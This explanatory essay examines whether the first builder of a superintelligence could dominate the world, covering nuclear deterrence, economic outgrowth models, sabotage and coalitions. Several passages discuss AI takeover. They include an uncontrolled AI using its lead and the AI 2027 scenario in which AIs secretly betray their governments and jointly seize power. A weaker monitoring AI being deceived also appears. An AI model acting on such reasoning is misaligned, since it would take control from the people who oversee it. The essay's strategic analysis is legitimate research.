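Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first actor to build a superintelligence will overpower all others. Its proponents expect that the leader could stop every other AI programme by attacking or threatening to attack. Some hope that a coalition of democracies could get so far ahead that diplomacy would be enough. They also assume that the people who build a superintelligence can control it. If the builders can't, the AI itself will decide what to do with the lead.

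### Would an AI use an advantage that people might not?

The United States did not try to rule the world during its four years as the only nuclear power. In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be less likely to pass up the chance, because several things that restrain people would restrain an AI less. Wu lists these restraints as bounded utility functions, non-maximising decision rules, confusion and uncertainty, and coordination problems.

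A utility function scores outcomes by how much someone wants them, and a bounded one has a maximum score. Suppose a president scores the present situation at 90, ruling the world at 100 and a lost war at 0. A bid for world rule then makes sense only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. An AI that values resources without limit might score its present situation at 1, ruling the world at 1,000 and defeat at 0, so it would take any chance of success better than one in a thousand.

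People also follow rules, such as never starting a war, without calculating whether an exception would benefit them. They are often unsure whether a plan would work. And a human leader needs thousands of officers and officials, any of whom may refuse or plot against the others, while an AI could give the work to copies of itself.

The point about copies is the most convincing of these, provided the copies share the same goals. The other arguments depend on how people build the AI. Developers could give it bounded goals or train it to follow rules. A superintelligence that has never fought another one would also have to guess how the fight would go. Wu adds that an AI with several objectives might find that ruling the world is not the best way to meet them. If the AI obeys a government, the government's hesitations would still affect what the AI does.

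Even an AI that tries to dominate may fail. If resisting is easier than dominating, as Wu argues, a follower can be well behind and still be safe. An AI that can break into a rival's systems also needs time to take them over, and the rival can use that time to find a defence.

Wu also points out that the leader can't disable a competitor it doesn't know about. Such a competitor could emerge if a superintelligence can grow from a simple program that a small team could write in secret. Today's leading systems need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, so a secret project would probably be weak. A stolen copy of the leader's own model, running on a modest number of chips, seems a more likely hidden rival.

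### Getting past nuclear weapons

A country can deter an attack without being able to win a war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give the example of the United States, which might win an all-out war with China but is not willing to lose a major city in the process. They conclude that a superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine a nuclear power's threat to retaliate.

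They set a second condition, that the gain in military strength must be extremely fast or sudden. If it were gradual, other states could keep up with projects of their own. And if other states could see early on where the leader's project was heading, they could interfere.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several advances that might defeat nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could reveal where missile submarines are. AI might also locate every mobile launcher on land, or make missile defence good enough to stop a counterattack. The paper distinguishes these from weapons that leave nuclear forces intact, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. The owner of such a cyberweapon could subdue many opponents but would still have to fear the nuclear powers.

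Finding almost all of a rival's weapons is not enough. Suppose the rival has ten missile submarines at sea and the leader has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one:

chance of destroying all ten = 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

If the leader attacks ten submarines and each attack has a 95 per cent chance of success, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one submarine survives, and a single submarine can destroy many cities. Even if each attack has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance that one survives is almost 10 per cent. These figures assume that the attacks are independent. In practice they would not be, because a detection method with a hidden flaw might miss all ten submarines, and a very good one might find them all.

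The leader would also have to build and deploy whatever its AI designs, and faster thinking does little to speed up work in a shipyard. Attacking the rival's command systems with software could be much quicker. But the leader could not fully test such an attack without revealing it, and would risk losing its own cities if the attack failed.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might avoid this problem by never attacking anyone. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls his conclusions tentative and deliberately leaves military intervention out of the argument.

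Davidson expects economic growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output, and so on. A larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one, and the gap between them would widen. (Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.)

If a country with 60 per cent of world output neither trades with other countries nor lets them copy its technology, then under Davidson's growth formula its share rises to 86 per cent by the time its economy has grown tenfold, and to 98 per cent by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

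Trade makes a permanent lead harder to achieve. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, so if everyone got the same AI at once, the other countries could form a trading bloc with 75 per cent and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the others behind.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI might get that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The comparison works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times the current American share of 25 per cent would be 200 per cent. The ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 per cent of world output. The United States and its allies together already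 produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, however. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and without it America would have to rediscover much of what the company knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. But the leader would still have the same share of world output, and if its economy were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

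### Why the leader would have to stop copying

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most serious objection to the idea that a lead could be permanent. Other countries can copy what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. The mere announcement of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 made similar systems easier to build. A buyer can also take apart a robot or a chip to learn how it works.

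He expects that, by default, the leader's own companies would spread its technology. AI supplies mental work, which is worth most when combined with factories, machines and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI systems would therefore tell workers in German factories how to build better robots. AI companies would compete to sell this service, and the new robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

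To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make the country richer in the short term. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try this.

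Members of a victorious bloc would have some reason to worry about one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could forbid part of the country from breaking away.

Growth alone might not make the lead permanent, because the leader would eventually run out of new technology to discover and the others would catch up. Davidson therefore adds a second step, in which the leader claims resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country had 90 per cent of world output when it became possible to capture the rest, it might claim 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, and would keep them after its technological lead had gone.

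Davidson also considers a single company, which he thinks is unlikely to succeed. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as machines and factories. If a company bought $1 trillion of it and could double it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI can do all human work, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion by then. He later wrote that he should have assumed the more capable AI that exists after a software intelligence explosion, which makes the faster doubling more plausible.

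### Can copying keep pace?

Kokotajlo disagreed that the leader would need much effort to keep its lead. He had argued in 2019 that leaks and spying speed up less than research does, and he now applied this to Davidson's case. Suppose technology in the leading country advances at 100 times the normal rate. If foreign engineers still need a year to take a product apart and build their own version, the leading country will by then have made as much progress as it would in a century at the normal rate.

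Davidson replied that the copiers would be using AI too. Kokotajlo agreed that copying could almost keep pace if both sides had equally good AI, but he was thinking of a leader several months ahead in an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario he co-wrote, when the leader's algorithms are improving at 100 times the normal speed, a project six months behind still has AI that is worse than the best human researchers.

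Davidson conceded that in such a fast scenario, Germany might be unable to catch up by using a follower's AI. He estimated that a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. But Germany might still have access to the leader's AI if competing companies sold it. And once AI software had reached its limits, Germany would soon have equally good AI and could catch up if industry still had years of growth ahead.

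Their disagreement was therefore about how quickly an economy of robots could grow. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have more than half of the world's useful industry before the follower's AI catches up. Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether physical capital could double in under three months so soon after a software explosion. Neither has much evidence, because nobody has built a robot economy, but the usual delays in building factories favour Davidson's caution.

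They also disagreed about companies that the leader can't easily replace, such as ASML. ASML could refuse a bad deal, wait six months and sell to the follower instead, so it could demand a large share of the profits. Kokotajlo suggested that a superintelligence could buy ASML, bribe its staff or build the machines itself. Davidson thought building the machines would probably take many months.

Kokotajlo also expected the leader to slow its rivals down, which Davidson thought might be Kokotajlo's strongest argument. If the leader could stop anyone else from building a superintelligence for years, ASML would have no other customer to wait for, and nobody could use similar AI to copy the leader's products. But the leader would then be attacking its rivals, and outgrowing them was attractive mainly because it seemed not to require that.

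A larger economy also doesn't guarantee power over other countries. A fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. A country with nearly all of the world's output would probably find a way to neutralise nuclear weapons eventually, but it would first have to survive while nuclear-armed neighbours watched it grow.

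### RAND's model of a growing lead

Davidson's argument assumes that bigger economies grow faster. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines the conditions under which a lead would reinforce itself. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it.

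Leaving out the initial head start and any shortage of hardware, the first two gaps change as follows:

growth of quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap

growth of use gap = c × quality gap + d × use gap

Each gap in the model is the logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs. If a is negative, the follower catches up in quality through copying and its own research. If a is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's progress more than copying helps the follower, as in an intelligence explosion. b is how much a bloc's AI improves through use, for example by supplying data, and c is how much better AI encourages wider use. d is always negative in the model, because followers tend to adopt a technology eventually.

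A lead can grow without an intelligence explosion, even when a and d are both negative. This happens if:

b × c > a × d

Suppose each gap would close by 20 per cent a year if left alone, so a and d are both −0.2. If b and c are both 0.3, then b × c is 0.09, which is larger than a × d, at 0.04. The two effects together are then strong enough to make both gaps grow, eventually by about 10 per cent a year, even though the leader's ideas keep leaking.

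If hardware is scarce, the leader can use its higher income to buy more of it. More hardware allows wider use, which improves the AI and raises income again. A chip shortage can protect the lead if the leader expands its supply faster than the follower can. Sytsma calls leads that grow through use and investment "accumulation-driven", to distinguish them from those that involve an intelligence explosion.

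Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A leader that far ahead could put 10 per cent of its income into hardware and spend as much in one year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten. In about 20 per cent of runs, the gap tended to close. In the remaining runs it tended to widen, but only slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average 30 per cent richer.

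Half the runs ended in dominance, but that share depends on the range Sytsma chose for the parameter a, so it isn't an estimate of how likely dominance is. Sytsma drew a at random from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, and in this model the gap always grows when a is positive. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 reached the 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, almost all through hardware. Anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should therefore expect dominance far less often than the model produced it.

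Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower tries to cut the leader off from advanced chips, supplies and new infrastructure. In "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table shows how often these measures prevented a 100-fold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

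| Follower's response | Accumulation-driven leads | Leads with an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 30% | 3% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 68% | 6% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 93% | 12% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 19% | 1% |

The 93 per cent figure comes from only about 80 runs and requires the strongest version of the policy. The model also assumes that the follower can carry out the policy. A country with a fifth of the leader's income could hardly cut off the leader's chip supply unless it or an ally controlled a company like ASML.

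Denial does little against an intelligence explosion partly because Sytsma defined even the strong version as lowering a by only 0.06. If a is 0.3, the gap keeps growing almost as fast as it would without denial. An attack that destroyed the leader's data centres would have a much larger effect, but the model includes only economic measures.

In a shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though some explosions produced that gap in only three. Earlier, weaker measures worked better than later, stronger ones. The model covers income but not military power or alliances. In the model, catching up also never gets easier as the follower falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if it did, the gap might grow very large but would eventually stop growing.

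### Sabotage before it is too late

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to take more drastic measures, sabotaging or threatening to sabotage any rival's project that seems about to achieve dominance through AI. They could secretly interfere with training runs or, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. States have reason to fear such a project whether it succeeds or fails, because a rival could use a superintelligence it controls to threaten their survival, and losing control of one would endanger everybody.

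"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so no state can count on finishing one that its rivals find intolerable, and that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep the standoff stable, it suggests that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let one another see what happens inside them.

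Sabotage would be effective because it can destroy things that are slow to replace. The leader can keep spare copies of a model's weights on a few disks, but it may need years to replace a large data centre. But a covert attack that only interrupts training for two months would leave most of a six-month lead intact.

MAIM is less reliable than nuclear deterrence because a bid for dominance is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. A missile launch is clearly an attack, but a state that trains a better model may be seeking world domination or a commercial product. Much of an intelligence explosion could also happen inside existing data centres, with little visible change from outside. The transparency that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would help, but a state that hopes to win has reason to refuse it.

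Their own historical example is also mixed. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, which shows that states do think about such attacks. But the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Katzke and Futerman agree that rivals would have a strong motive to attack, and see this as a reason not to race at all. A rival would have to attack before the superintelligence was finished, and might gamble that it could keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. They think each state would prefer that nobody race, and would race only if it expected the others to. If so, an agreement that all sides can verify would be better for everyone than a balance of threats.

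A leader can also use sabotage, and it probably has better hacking systems. If it knows that a rival will catch up in six months, it could spend those months slowing that rival down. The threat of sabotage therefore protects followers only while they can still retaliate, and it gives both sides a reason to strike early.

### Coalitions of followers

Followers that are too weak to catch up alone could combine their resources. Suppose the leader has 30 per cent of the world's AI chips and five followers share the rest equally. Together they have 2.3 times as many chips as the leader. If software efficiency triples every year, roughly its recent pace, the extra chips make up for a nine-month lag in software. Forethought's median estimate is that fully automated AI research would make software progress eight times as fast. At that pace, the same chips would make up for a lag of only five weeks.

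A coalition could therefore overtake the leader if it formed early, but might be too late if it formed during an intelligence explosion. The calculation also assumes that the followers share everything, including their best methods. Rival companies and governments would be reluctant to do that, and the leader could offer one of them a good deal to stay out of the coalition.

A coalition can also control more of what the leader needs. The full-stack denial in Sytsma's model would be hard for one poor follower but much easier for a group that included the makers of advanced chips and of the machines that print them. The leader might have stockpiled chips, but it would need many more than it could store to grow a hundredfold.

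### Bargains between unequal AIs

A much stronger AI may still prefer a deal to a fight. Suppose two AIs could fight for control of resources worth 100, the war would destroy 20 of them, and the stronger side would win with a probability of 90 per cent:

stronger AI's expected gain from war = 0.9 × 80 = 72

weaker AI's expected gain from war = 0.1 × 80 = 8

Any peaceful division that gives the stronger AI more than 72 and the weaker one more than 8 is better for both than fighting. The weaker AI could get anything from 8 to 28, depending on how well it bargains.

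The agreement may not last, because the balance of power may change. Suppose the stronger AI accepts 75, and six months later its chance of winning has risen to 99 per cent. War would now bring it about 79, so it has a reason to break the agreement. A weaker AI that foresees this may prefer to fight while it still has a 10 per cent chance of winning.

*AI 2027* describes a way around this problem. In one of its two endings, China's AI is weaker than its American rival but could make a war very bloody. It offers to betray the Chinese government in return for property rights in distant parts of space, and the two AIs jointly design a third to enforce the deal. In the other ending, both AIs are secretly disloyal to their governments. The new AI they design takes power from people in both countries and divides resources between its two makers according to their strength at the time.

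The scenario is fiction, and it is unclear whether such a deal could work. The stronger AI might hide a flaw in the jointly designed system that the weaker AI could not find. But if a reliable enforcer were possible, the leader would not have to keep its technological lead. A lead that would have lasted six months could give it a permanently larger share, and the enforcing AI would be a singleton, since nobody could overrule it.

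Wu hopes that competition among AIs would protect people, because an AI has a reason to stop its competitors from exterminating humanity if they would gain more from the extermination than it would. But AIs that can make binding deals might no longer need to block one another, and people would then lose that protection unless they were party to the deal.

### Can a government respond in time?

A human government can't speed up its decisions to match an AI. Suppose it needs one month to notice that a rival's AI is improving dangerously fast, two to decide what to do and one to prepare an attack. If the leader has a six-month lead, those four months leave the government two to spare. But at ten years of progress per year, the leader will have made more than three years of progress by then, and an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person will have had 33 subjective years to prepare for the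 attack.

Those 33 years matter most if the leader can win with software. An AI that could disable its rivals' computers might need only days, and no parliament or cabinet could debate a response in that time. If the leader has to build factories, launch interceptors or fill the sea with sensors, the work takes calendar time and other governments can watch it happen. Outgrowing the world would take years in most of Sytsma's runs, and probably many months even if Kokotajlo is right about robots.

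Governments can shorten the delay by deciding beforehand what they would do, as nuclear powers do with plans for retaliation. Sytsma advises them to prepare their options early, because a follower that waits for certainty can miss its best chance. But they would need a warning sign that appears early enough and rarely gives a false alarm, and nobody has yet shown that such a sign exists for an intelligence explosion.

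A government could also let its own AI watch the leader and recommend or even start a response. This would remove most of the human delay, but the government would be relying on a weaker system to judge a stronger one, which might be able to deceive it. If the weaker system could act without human approval, a false alarm could lead to an attack before anyone had checked it.
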